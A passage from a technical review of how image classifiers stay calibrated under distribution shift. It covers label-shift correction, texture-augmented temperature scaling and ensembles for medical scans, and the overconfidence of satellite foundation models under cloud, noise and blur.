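| Art, cartoons and sketches → photographs | ResNet-50 | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
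| ImageNet photographs → sketches | ViT-L | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.327 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

The method reduced ECE by about two thirds or more in these cases, and accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points in any test of top-class calibration. Its advantage over the best competing method was not always large. PseudoCal, which blends pairs of new images into artificial calibration data, had an ECE of 0.091 on the MNIST digits and 0.157 on the sketches, but a much worse 0.524 on the house numbers.

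An ECE of 0.215 would still be unacceptable in a hospital. The method assumes that $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, and it also needs the second output to estimate $c(x)$ well on images unlike those with labels. The second requirement is a likely weak point because that output uses the same internal features as the classifier. If the network extracts the same features from a blurred house number as from a clean handwritten 7, the classifier will probably be wrong and the estimate of $c(x)$ too high.

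### When the class frequencies change

Label shift needs a different correction, because $P(y \mid x)$ changes while the inputs within each class stay the same. Let $p(y)$ be the class frequencies in training and $q(y)$ those in deployment. Bayes' rule gives $P(x \mid y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/p(y)$ for a fixed input. Multiplying by the new frequencies and making the results add up to one gives

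$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_k P_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\,q(k)/p(k)}$$

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases gives an input a score of 0.9, and 10% of deployed cases are positive. The positive class gets 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.18 and the negative class gets 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18, so the corrected probability is 0.5. If only 1% of deployed cases are positive, it is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198) = 0.08, and eleven out of twelve such alarms are false. (Tests of malware detectors with unrealistic class ratios hide the same problem.)

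The correction assumes that the original 0.9 was calibrated. If the detector was overconfident and the right value was 0.8, the corrected probability at 10% positives should be 0.31, not 0.5. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) therefore recommends calibrating on the old data first.

The correction adds $\log(q(y)/p(y))$ to each class's logit. Temperature scaling can't do this because it only divides the logits. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* by making class frequencies at deployment increasingly unequal, up to a ratio of 10 to 1, on 30 medical image tasks. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling was not enough to prevent it. Adding one constant per class and weighting the calibration cases by $q(y)/p(y)$ kept the error close to zero, even when the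 assumed frequencies were slightly wrong. On the two-class tasks, this reduced the loss from wrong decisions by 25% on average compared with no recalibration.

Godau and colleagues created the shift by leaving out images, so the label shift assumption held by construction. A real new hospital may also have different scanners and patients. Still, the correction needs only an estimate of how common each disease is, and it seems underused. Of 53 publications since 2020 that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

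### Estimating class frequencies without labels

Often nobody knows the new class frequencies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of an X-ray classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the classifier misses some patients with pneumonia and flags some without it.

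Its error rates on old labelled data make it possible to work backwards. Say a detector flags 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, and it flags 18% of all deployed cases. If $q$ is the share of positives, then

$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q) = 0.18, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.10.$$

With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations, $\mu = C w$. Here $C_{ij}$ is the share of old cases that the classifier assigns to class $i$ and that belong to class $j$, and $\mu_i$ is the share of new cases that it assigns to class $i$. Solving the system gives the ratio $w_j = q(j)/p(j)$ for every class. The classifier needn't be accurate or calibrated, but every class in deployment must occur in the training data, and the matrix $C$ must be invertible. It isn't invertible if the classifier can't distinguish some of the classes.

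A poor classifier also makes the estimate unstable. An error of one percentage point in the share of flagged cases shifts $q$ by 1.25 points when the flag rates are 90% and 10%, but by 10 points when they are 55% and 45%.

Epidemiologists had already used an estimator similar to Lipton and colleagues' in 1966. An alternative from 2002 starts with the class frequencies in the training data, corrects the classifier's probabilities for each new case, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that this method beat Lipton and colleagues' estimator when the classifier's probabilities were first calibrated with a constant for each class. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under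 label shift* (2021), recalibrating with estimated frequencies worked almost as well as with the true ones.

All of these estimates depend on the label-shift assumption. Suppose a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, so that the detector flags 18% of healthy patients instead of 10%, and none of the new patients is ill. The detector again flags 18% of all cases, so the equation again gives $q = 0.10$. To check the assumption, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the old cases by the estimated class ratios and testing whether their features match those of the new cases. This might well reveal the cloudier images, but there are changes that no such test can find.

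### What unlabelled inputs can't show

A hypothetical clinic predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient coughs. In the training data, 10% of patients have pneumonia. Of these, 80% cough, compared with 20% of the others, so a coughing patient has a 31% chance of having pneumonia. Later, half of all patients cough.

Under label shift, the share of ill patients must have risen to 50%, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is now 0.8. Under covariate shift, perhaps because dusty air makes people cough whether or not they are ill, that probability is still 0.31 and 17% of all patients are ill. Both accounts fit the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data perfectly, so collecting more unlabelled data wouldn't help to choose between them. If concept drift is also possible, any rate of illness fits the data.

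Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be worked out from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(y \mid x)$. A method that is right under covariate shift will therefore be wrong under some label shifts, and vice versa.

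The limit also applies to calibration. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) proved for two classes that a perfect method for any one of three problems, calibrating on new data, estimating class frequencies or predicting accuracy, could be used to solve the other two. For example, averaging perfectly calibrated probabilities gives the share of positive cases.

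Methods that don't need new labels can still be useful if their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the old data. The share of new cases above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data. On a wide range of image and text benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It probably works because confidence usually falls at least somewhat when accuracy does, but it must fail on some shifts, and we can't tell which ones from the unlabelled data.

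A few labels can distinguish covariate shift from label shift when no amount of unlabelled data can. If the clinic tested 20 coughing patients for pneumonia, it would expect about 6 positive results under covariate shift and 16 under label shift.

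## Medical and natural images from new places and scanners

A hospital that buys a new scanner usually has many labelled images from the old machine and none from the new one. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested which calibration methods still work in this situation. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on images from other machines, hospitals, countries or styles of picture. Unlike importance weighting, which needs unlabelled images from the new source, the methods in this study used no images from it.

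| Task | Classes | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | One scanner model | Five other models, and another image type from the first |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One US hospital | Another US hospital |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal images | 5 | United States | France and India |
| Tumours in tissue samples (Camelyon17) | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
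| Animals in camera-trap pictures (iWildCam) | 182 | Some locations | Other locations |
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Everyday things (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches |

Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles on WILDS, a collection that includes Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and the five hospitals in Camelyon17 do this slightly differently, so the same kind of tumour can differ in colour between hospitals.

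### Why natural shifts are a harder test

An artificial corruption, such as fog added to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, changes how the images look while their subjects and the class frequencies stay the same. In the chest X-ray and retina tasks, the machines, the patients and the frequency of disease all change together. This combines covariate shift with label shift, and a single temperature can't correct for new class frequencies.

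A method chosen for its results on artificial corruptions can make a classifier worse on images from a new place. AugMix trains a network on randomly distorted and blended versions of each image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, found that AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from 74% to 82% and cut ECE from 0.235 to 0.110. When a tumour classifier was tested on tissue from a new hospital, AugMix lowered accuracy from 87% to 71% and raised ECE from 0.122 to 0.170.

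### Training losses that limit confidence

Ordinary training keeps rewarding larger logits even after an image network classifies every training image correctly. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives that weaken this reward.

*Label smoothing* changes the labels. If $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and there are $C$ classes, the new target is

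$$\tilde{y} = (1 - \lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$ and four levels of breast density, the true class gets a target of 0.9625 and each of the others gets 0.0125. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, so raising the true class's probability above 0.9625 now increases the loss.

*Entropy regularisation* keeps the labels but subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss:

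$$L = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the network's probabilities, so this term lowers the loss when the network is less confident. The study used $\alpha = 0.1$. In a two-class task, for a case that the network can always get right, the loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.99995, so the term barely limits confidence. The loss is lowest at 0.975 with label smoothing alone, and at 0.963 with both.

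*Focal loss* multiplies each image's ordinary loss by $(1 - p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With $\gamma = 3$, an image with $p_y = 0.9$ contributes a thousandth of its usual loss, so raising $p_y$ to 0.99 reduces the loss very little.

Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best probabilities after the shift among networks trained from scratch and not corrected afterwards. It had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. The result is more convincing because Roschewitz and colleagues chose the strength of each technique using only data like the training data and kept it fixed for all tasks, as a hospital would have to do.

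However, once the team applied a correction after training, such as temperature scaling, the choice of training loss hardly mattered. Special losses are therefore mostly useful to people who can't add a correction step.

### Corrections that differ from image to image

Temperature scaling treats a clear scan and a strange one alike. Two newer methods choose a separate temperature for each image.

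*Energy-based calibration*, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, uses a single number, the energy, to summarise how large the logits are:

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Familiar images tend to have large logits and therefore low energy. The method then works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the calibration set.
2. Collect some images that have nothing to do with the task.
3. Fit one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of the calibration images that the network classifies correctly. Fit another, $P_2$, to the energies of the misclassified and unrelated images.
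4. Give each image the temperature $T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$, with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ chosen to minimise the squared error of the resulting probabilities. The target for an unrelated image is zero for every class.

Suppose $T_0 = 1.5$ and both $\theta$ values are 1. An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.07. If the curves have heights of 0.4 and 0.1 at that energy, the image's temperature is 1.2, and its confidence rises from 0.83 at $T_0$ to 0.89. An image with logits of 2, 0.5 and 0 has an energy of −2.31. If the heights there are 0.1 and 0.4, the temperature is 1.8, and the confidence falls from 0.61 at $T_0$ to 0.57.

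Both bell curves are close to zero for energies unlike any in the calibration stage, so the formula gives an image with extremely large logits $T_0$. This is a weakness because inputs far from the training data have such logits, and their overconfidence should be the worst according to the theorem on ReLU networks.

*Density-aware calibration*, from 2023, instead uses the network's internal features to measure how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours at several layers, and adjusts the temperature accordingly. It supplements other corrections. In the Imperial College tests, it helped substantially on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue samples, and had little effect on chest X-rays, Living17 and Entity30.

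### Why pictures of textures help

Energy-based calibration had achieved the best reported results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, but it had an advantage because it was the only method that used unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore gave the older methods the same images, which were photographs of textures. For temperature scaling, they labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, mixed the textures into the calibration set, and fitted the temperature as usual.

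This simple version did at least as well as energy-based calibration and was the most consistent method across tasks. For single networks, the corrections that used textures had the lowest ECE and Brier scores after the shift on all eight tasks. Their advantage over corrections without textures was statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly from one another. So the gain seems to come from the textures and hardly at all from the energy formula.

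Photographs of textures can improve a mammogram classifier by raising its fitted temperature. Each texture's label gives every class the same probability, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are also equal. Temperature scaling can only bring them closer to equal by raising the temperature. Each texture therefore raises the fitted temperature, and the effect is stronger if the network is confident about that texture.

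Take a two-class network whose logits always differ by 3, which means a confidence of 0.95, and which is right on 90% of the calibration images. Ordinary temperature scaling gives $T = 1.37$ and a confidence of 0.90. Now add one texture for every ten calibration images, and suppose that the network is equally confident about those. A texture has the same effect as an answer that is right half the time, so the fitted confidence becomes

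$$\frac{10 \times 0.90 + 1 \times 0.50}{11} = 0.864$$

and the temperature rises to 1.63. If a new scanner lowers accuracy to 80% without changing the logits, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 6 points instead of 10. On the old scanner, the network is now underconfident by 4 points, where it had been calibrated.

The textures contain no information about the new scanner, and the correction is the same whether accuracy falls to 80%, falls to 60% or doesn't fall at all. It works because accuracy usually does fall, which is also why the textures don't have to resemble the new images. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed that the textures were much closer to the photographs than to the medical images in the network's features, yet helped with both.

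The number of textures determines how much confidence falls. The team tried texture sets from 2% to 100% of the calibration set's size. The best size depended on the task, but 10% was a good compromise for most methods and tasks. The team judged this partly by results on the shifted test images, so 10% may suit a new task slightly less well than the results suggest.

The underconfidence in the example also appeared in the experiments. On five of the eight tasks (chest X-rays, retinas, tissue, Living17 and Entity30), methods with lower ECE after the shift tended to have higher ECE on familiar images. A hospital may find this trade-off acceptable. With the costs used earlier, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, an underconfident classifier wastes at most 5 per scan, the cost of an unnecessary review, while an overconfident one can waste several times as much. ECE doesn't reflect this difference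 because it counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

### Pretrained encoders and the order of averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 240 of the networks from scratch and started the other 180 from large pretrained image encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP. The pretrained networks were better calibrated on both familiar and new images, whichever correction the team used. Size can't explain this, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a transformer of the same size did better with DINOv2's pretraining than without it. For some tasks, the shift may have been smaller for the pretrained networks. The web pictures used to train an encoder probably include many sketches and paintings, but fewer mammograms. Textures still improved the calibration of single pretrained networks.

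The team also built ensembles by averaging three randomly chosen networks. Averaging improved calibration after the shift, as in Google's 2019 comparison, and did so with every correction the team tried. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave lower ECE on new images, while fitting one temperature to the average gave lower ECE on familiar images in five tasks.

The likely reason is that the average of calibrated networks is underconfident. Suppose the averaged prediction of three calibrated networks has a confidence of 0.86 on familiar scans but is right on 90% of them. On scans from a new machine the networks disagree more, so confidence falls to 0.82 while accuracy falls to 80%, a gap of only 2 points. If engineers instead fit the temperature after averaging, they raise the confidence on familiar scans to 0.90, and the confidence on the new scans might be 0.86, which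 is 6 points too high.

Textures often made ensembles worse. They raised ECE after the shift on retinal images, mammograms and tissue samples, and did more harm on familiar images. Averaging had probably already lowered confidence enough, and the textures then lowered it too far. This is a good reason not to combine remedies just because each works alone. The best combination overall was to fine-tune pretrained encoders, fit an ordinary temperature to each, and then average their predictions.

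Some newer networks may need their confidence lowered even less. Hekler (2025) reports that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three recent image architectures, are systematically underconfident on familiar images, and that their calibration error shrinks as the shift grows. The error shrinks because accuracy falls towards the stated confidence. For such a network, a temperature fitted on familiar images would be below 1 and raise confidence, removing the underconfidence that would have helped once accuracy fell on shifted images.

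### Harder calibration sets

Textures lower confidence by an arbitrary amount. A more principled alternative is to damage labelled images and measure how much accuracy really falls. Tomani (2021), in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, proposed altering the calibration images before fitting the correction. In the same year, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, added a way to choose the amount of damage:

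1. Take the labelled calibration images and make five more copies of the set, pixelated at increasing strength.
2. Fit a separate temperature on each of the six sets.
3. Compute the network's mean confidence on the new, unlabelled images. A sample of 100 is enough.
4. Use the temperature from the set with the closest mean confidence.

If the mean confidence is 0.82 on clean images, 0.71 on mildly pixelated ones and 0.60 on strongly pixelated ones, new images with a mean of 0.62 use the temperature fitted on the strongly pixelated set. A simpler version fits one temperature on all six sets pooled together, which requires no new images. The table shows ECE for both methods.

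| New images | No correction | Ordinary temperature | Matched set | Pooled sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 0.223 | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.159 |
| Real photographs after training on computer graphics (mean of 6 networks) | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Office-Home, objects in another style (mean of 12 shifts) | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

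Matching worked well on sketches, even though they look nothing like pixelated photographs. The method requires only that new images be about as hard to classify as pixelated images with the same mean confidence. TransCal, the importance-weighting method, had an ECE of 0.522 on the same sketches, though it was the best method on Office-Home, with an ECE of 0.113.

On Office-Home, matching was slightly worse than doing nothing. In four of the twelve shifts, its ECE was the same as ordinary temperature scaling's, which suggests that the new images had about the same mean confidence as clean ones and the method chose the undamaged set. In one of these four, ECE was 0.281. The networks had also trained on unlabelled images in the new style, with a technique that makes features from both styles similar. This may have kept their confidence high when they were wrong, which would hide the shift from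 a method that relies on falling confidence to detect it.

Roschewitz and colleagues did not include damaged calibration sets in their comparison, so it is unclear whether they would beat textures on medical images.

### Training on images without fine detail

Zhang and colleagues wanted to prevent the problem during training. They argue that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, and that networks become overconfident because they rely on it. Their method removes fine detail from 5% of the training images in each pass through the data. Much like strong JPEG compression, it splits each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, breaks each block into coarse and fine patterns, and rounds away most of the fine ones.

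Filtering alone made networks underconfident on normal photographs, with an ECE of 0.115 on CIFAR-10. The method therefore also computes a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered images. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main loss and $c$ the gradient of this calibration error. If $g \cdot c$ is negative, a training step that reduces the main loss would increase the calibration error, so the method removes the conflicting part:

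$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\,c$$

With $g = (2, -1)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(2, 0)$. A small step in that direction still reduces the main loss but leaves the calibration error almost unchanged. With this addition, ECE on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.007. Training from scratch took about 18% longer than normal.

The table compares ECE after two kinds of shift. *Mixup* trains on blends of two images and their labels, and *dual focal loss* is a variant of focal loss.

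| Training method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, with temperature scaling | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.235 | 0.172 | 0.122 |
| Label smoothing | 0.164 | 0.184 | 0.083 |
| Mixup | 0.148 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| AugMix | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.170 |
| Dual focal loss | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.027 |
| Frequency-based method | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.024 |

The frequency-based method had the lowest raw ECE on tissue from the new hospital, but its main loss, dual focal loss, accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 0.122 on its own. Mixup and dual focal loss both reached 0.021 after temperature scaling. In a separate experiment on variants of the method, the full version had an ECE of 0.011. The explanation about fine detail also fits noise better than staining, which changes the colour of whole regions and probably remains after much of the filtering.

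Calibration on Camelyon17 was much worse with transformers. The method lowered the ECE of a Swin-Tiny network from 0.160 to 0.082 and raised its accuracy from 83% to 91%. For ViT-Small, the method lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.101 but also lowered accuracy from 82% to 76%.

Temperature scaling raised ECE on corrupted photographs for networks trained with label smoothing, mixup or the frequency-based method. These methods probably leave a network slightly underconfident on clean images, which helps offset overconfidence on corrupted ones. Fitting a temperature on clean images removes that underconfidence, as it would for the networks that Hekler describes.

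On the camera-trap pictures, by contrast, temperature scaling cut the ECE of ordinary training from 0.150 to 0.036. The gain may be so large because the temperature was fitted on labelled validation images that also came from unfamiliar locations. That origin is probable because the networks in the experiment on variants were right on only 60–64% of the validation images, compared with 72–77% of the test images. If so, the temperature had already been adapted to one change of place. A hospital that can get labelled scans from any third site should probably try fitting the temperature on them before trying anything more elaborate.

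### A new scanner without labels

Without labels from the new scanner, a hospital can still make overconfidence less likely by averaging several fine-tuned encoders, each with its own temperature. This is a reasonable default because it did well across very different tasks, but the hospital can't measure how well calibrated the result is. A drop in mean confidence on the new scans means something has changed, but the Office-Home results show that an unchanged mean doesn't rule out a problem.

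Comparing calibration methods on old scans can't reliably identify the best one for new scans. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical models that combine images and text, ranked seven methods by expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data and again after a shift, for eight models. On retinal images, the two rankings were unrelated or reversed for most models.

Pathologists can rescan old glass slides on a new scanner, an option radiologists lack. The diagnosis stays the same, so this yields labelled images from the new machine, though not from new patients or a new staining process. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used paired scans of the same slides from five scanners to predict how a scanner alters a pretrained network's features. Their correction brought the features of the same tissue 16% to 39% closer together. They call this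 calibration, but it adjusts features, and whether it also improves confidence remains to be tested.

For mammograms and X-rays, someone has to label new scans. If the hospital plans to act without review on answers with confidence above 0.95, a radiologist could check 100 recent ones, chosen at random. The radiologist should find about five errors at most if the confidence is right, and about 15 if accuracy has fallen to 85%. A sample of this size would reveal a serious failure, but it could not distinguish 95% accuracy from 93%.

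## Satellite images under cloud, sensor noise and motion blur

Maps of crops, floods and buildings increasingly come from *geospatial foundation models*, large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Engineers usually keep the pretrained network, called the *encoder*, fixed and train only a small classifier on its features. On medical scans and everyday photographs, pretrained encoders were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested whether encoders stay calibrated when cloud, noise or blur degrades satellite images. Almost every encoder became badly overconfident, and those pretrained on satellite images did worse than those pretrained on everyday photographs.

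Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on pretrained satellite models and found that none reported a measure of calibration. Where the word "calibration" appears in the papers, it refers to the satellite's sensor. Robustness tests for these models, such as Li, Tao and colleagues' *REOBench* (2025), measure only accuracy. The 152 papers come from *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), in which Corley, Lehmann and colleagues found that even the accuracy figures are hard to compare. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark with nominally the same method. The figures differed by five percentage points or more in 47 of these, and by ten or more in 18. 39% of the papers released no model weights, so outsiders can't measure the calibration of those models.

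### Sixteen encoders with a simple classifier

Eight of the 16 encoders, including Clay, Prithvi, TerraMind and Panopticon, were trained on satellite or aerial images. Seven, including several ResNets and transformers, were trained on everyday photographs. The last applies random, untrained filters and serves as a baseline.

For an image with features $z$, the classifier computes $\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The team used the same kind of classifier for every encoder and tuned it for accuracy, not calibration. In four data sets, each image gets one label from 10 to 45 classes. Five others are segmentation tasks, in which every pixel gets a label, such as "building" or "cloud shadow". For these, a small decoder replaces the linear classifier.

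On undamaged images, the two groups of encoders performed almost equally well. Those pretrained on satellite images had a mean accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.839 and 0.038 for the others.

### How the damage is simulated

The team applied three kinds of damage, each at five strengths.

For *cloud*, a program overlays smooth, random patterns with soft edges on the image and adds matching shadows shifted to one side. Cloud covers about 20% of the pixels at strength 1 and all of them at strength 5. The team set the opacity separately for each data set.

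For *sensor noise*, the simulation follows the physics of a detector that counts photons. If $x$ is the true brightness of a pixel, the damaged value is

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\text{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta} + \sigma\epsilon$$

The first term is a random photon count with mean $\eta x$, rescaled to the original units. The second is the electronic noise from reading the detector, where $\epsilon$ follows a standard normal distribution. The count typically varies by 10, or 10%, for a pixel that receives 100 photons on average, and by 2, or 50%, for one that receives 4. Higher strengths lower $\eta$ and raise $\sigma$.

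*Motion blur* replaces each pixel with the average of a horizontal row of neighbours, to imitate a satellite moving while its shutter is open. The row is 3 pixels wide at strength 1 and 21 at strength 5. In a picture with 10-metre pixels, 21 pixels cover 210 metres on the ground, while in a sharper aerial picture they might cover only 10 metres. The same strength can therefore damage different data sets quite differently.

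### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

Under cloud, mean accuracy over the 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at strength 3 and 0.15 at strength 5. Sensor noise reduced accuracy more, to 0.15 and 0.08 at the same strengths. Motion blur had the smallest effect, with accuracies of 0.66 and 0.47.

Accuracy unavoidably falls under full cloud because the ground is hidden. A calibrated classifier would respond with low confidence. The table shows the ECE of seven encoders and the mean of each pretrained group.

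| Encoder | Pretraining images | Clean | Cloud 3 | Cloud 5 | Noise 3 | Blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticon | Satellite | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Clay | Satellite | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| TerraMind | Satellite | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Prithvi | Satellite | 0.062 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| ViT-L | Everyday | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
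| Swin-Tiny | Everyday | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Random filters | None | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Mean of 8 | Satellite | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mean of 7 | Everyday | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

At cloud strength 5, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the 16 encoders, with a mean of 0.50. Nearly all of this error was overconfidence, so mean confidence must have been about 0.65 when only 15% of the answers were right. Mean confidence on clean images was between 0.80 and 0.88, so it fell by only about 20 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 69.

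The encoders pretrained on satellite images had a higher mean ECE than the others for every kind and strength of damage. Different colour bands don't explain this, because the gap remained on the two data sets where every encoder received the same red, green and blue channels. There, at cloud strength 3, the satellite-pretrained encoders had an ECE of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the others.

### Why the clean ranking doesn't carry over

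An engineer who wants a well-calibrated encoder might choose one with a low ECE on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues tested this approach with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud strength 3 had a tau of 0.07. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 encoders, about 64 kept their order and 56 switched. Accuracy rankings carried over better under cloud, with a tau of 0.39, but under strong noise they carried over no better than ECE rankings. Each of these values is quite uncertain with only 16 encoders, but agreement with the clean ranking declined as all three kinds of damage increased.

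Part of the reason is probably that the clean ECEs differ so little. They all lie between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets contain only about 1,000 images, so chance can easily change the order. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Prithvi and Swin-Tiny have nearly the same clean ECE, but at cloud strength 3 Prithvi's is 0.59 and Swin-Tiny's is 0.09. A temperature fitted on clean images lowered Prithvi's ECE under cloud by 0.07 and raised Swin-Tiny's by the same amount, which suggests that Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny underconfident. Reporting mean confidence minus accuracy would have distinguished the two.

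However, the ECE rankings at cloud strengths 3 and 5 agree with a tau of 0.72. A test on labelled, moderately clouded images would therefore be a much better guide to calibration under severe cloud than any test on clean images.

Rankings from clean images also did not hold for segmentation, where the team tested only noise and blur because one data set is for cloud detection. Under noise, tau for the pixel-level ECE fell from 0.57 at strength 1 to about 0.05 at strength 3. Training the classifiers on 1% of the available images instead of 75% also changed most of the ECE ranking (0.28), while the accuracy ranking stayed similar (0.75).

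### Temperature scaling and ensembles

The team fitted a temperature for each encoder on 400 clean images. At cloud strength 3, the mean ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. For the other encoders, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251. As with the road signs in fog, a temperature fitted on clean images doesn't correct the confidence on degraded ones.

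Deep ensembles did best in Google's 2019 comparison, where each ensemble contained ten complete networks. Lehmann and colleagues instead built each ensemble from five small classifiers trained on the features of one frozen encoder. On average across their published results for cloud strength 3, the ensembles lowered ECE from 0.40 to about 0.36 for the encoders pretrained on satellite images and by less than 0.01 for the others. The five classifiers' predictions probably differed too little, since all five used the same distorted features. Ensembles of different encoders might do better, but the team didn't test them.

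### A Gaussian-process classifier

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* $k(z, z')$ specifies how closely the function's values at inputs $z$ and $z'$ should be related. After training, the process gives each new input a mean score and a variance, which is large where the training data provide little information.

For instance, take a single training point with a score of 4, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. If the kernel between a new input and the training point is $k$, then

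$$\text{mean} = \frac{4k}{1.1}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1.1}$$

When we go from a similar input with $k = 0.9$ to a very different one with $k = 0.1$, the mean score falls from 3.3 to 0.4 and the variance rises from 0.26 to 0.99. Both changes reduce confidence, which is what we want on unfamiliar images.

With $n$ training images, the calculation involves an $n \times n$ matrix, which would have 615 million entries for the largest data set here (24,800 images). The calculation also has no exact solution for classification. *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification* (Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2014) gives an approximate solution to both problems by summarising the data with a small number of *inducing points*. The satellite study used this method.

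The Gaussian-process classifier was about as accurate as the linear one. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it from 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images. If it cuts ECE under severe cloud from 0.50 to 0.25, it lowers the average ECE across clean and severely clouded images only when more than about 22% of them are severely clouded. An operator who can detect cloud could use the Gaussian-process classifier only for clouded images, although discarding fully clouded images seems more sensible.

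The test doesn't show the method at its best, because a kernel that weakens with distance gave unstable results and the team switched to a linear kernel, $k(z, z') = z \cdot z'$. With this kernel, the classifier is equivalent to a linear one with uncertain weights, much like the Bayesian last layer used to reduce overconfidence far from the training data. The classifier's variance depends on the size and direction of the features, not directly on the distance to the nearest training image.

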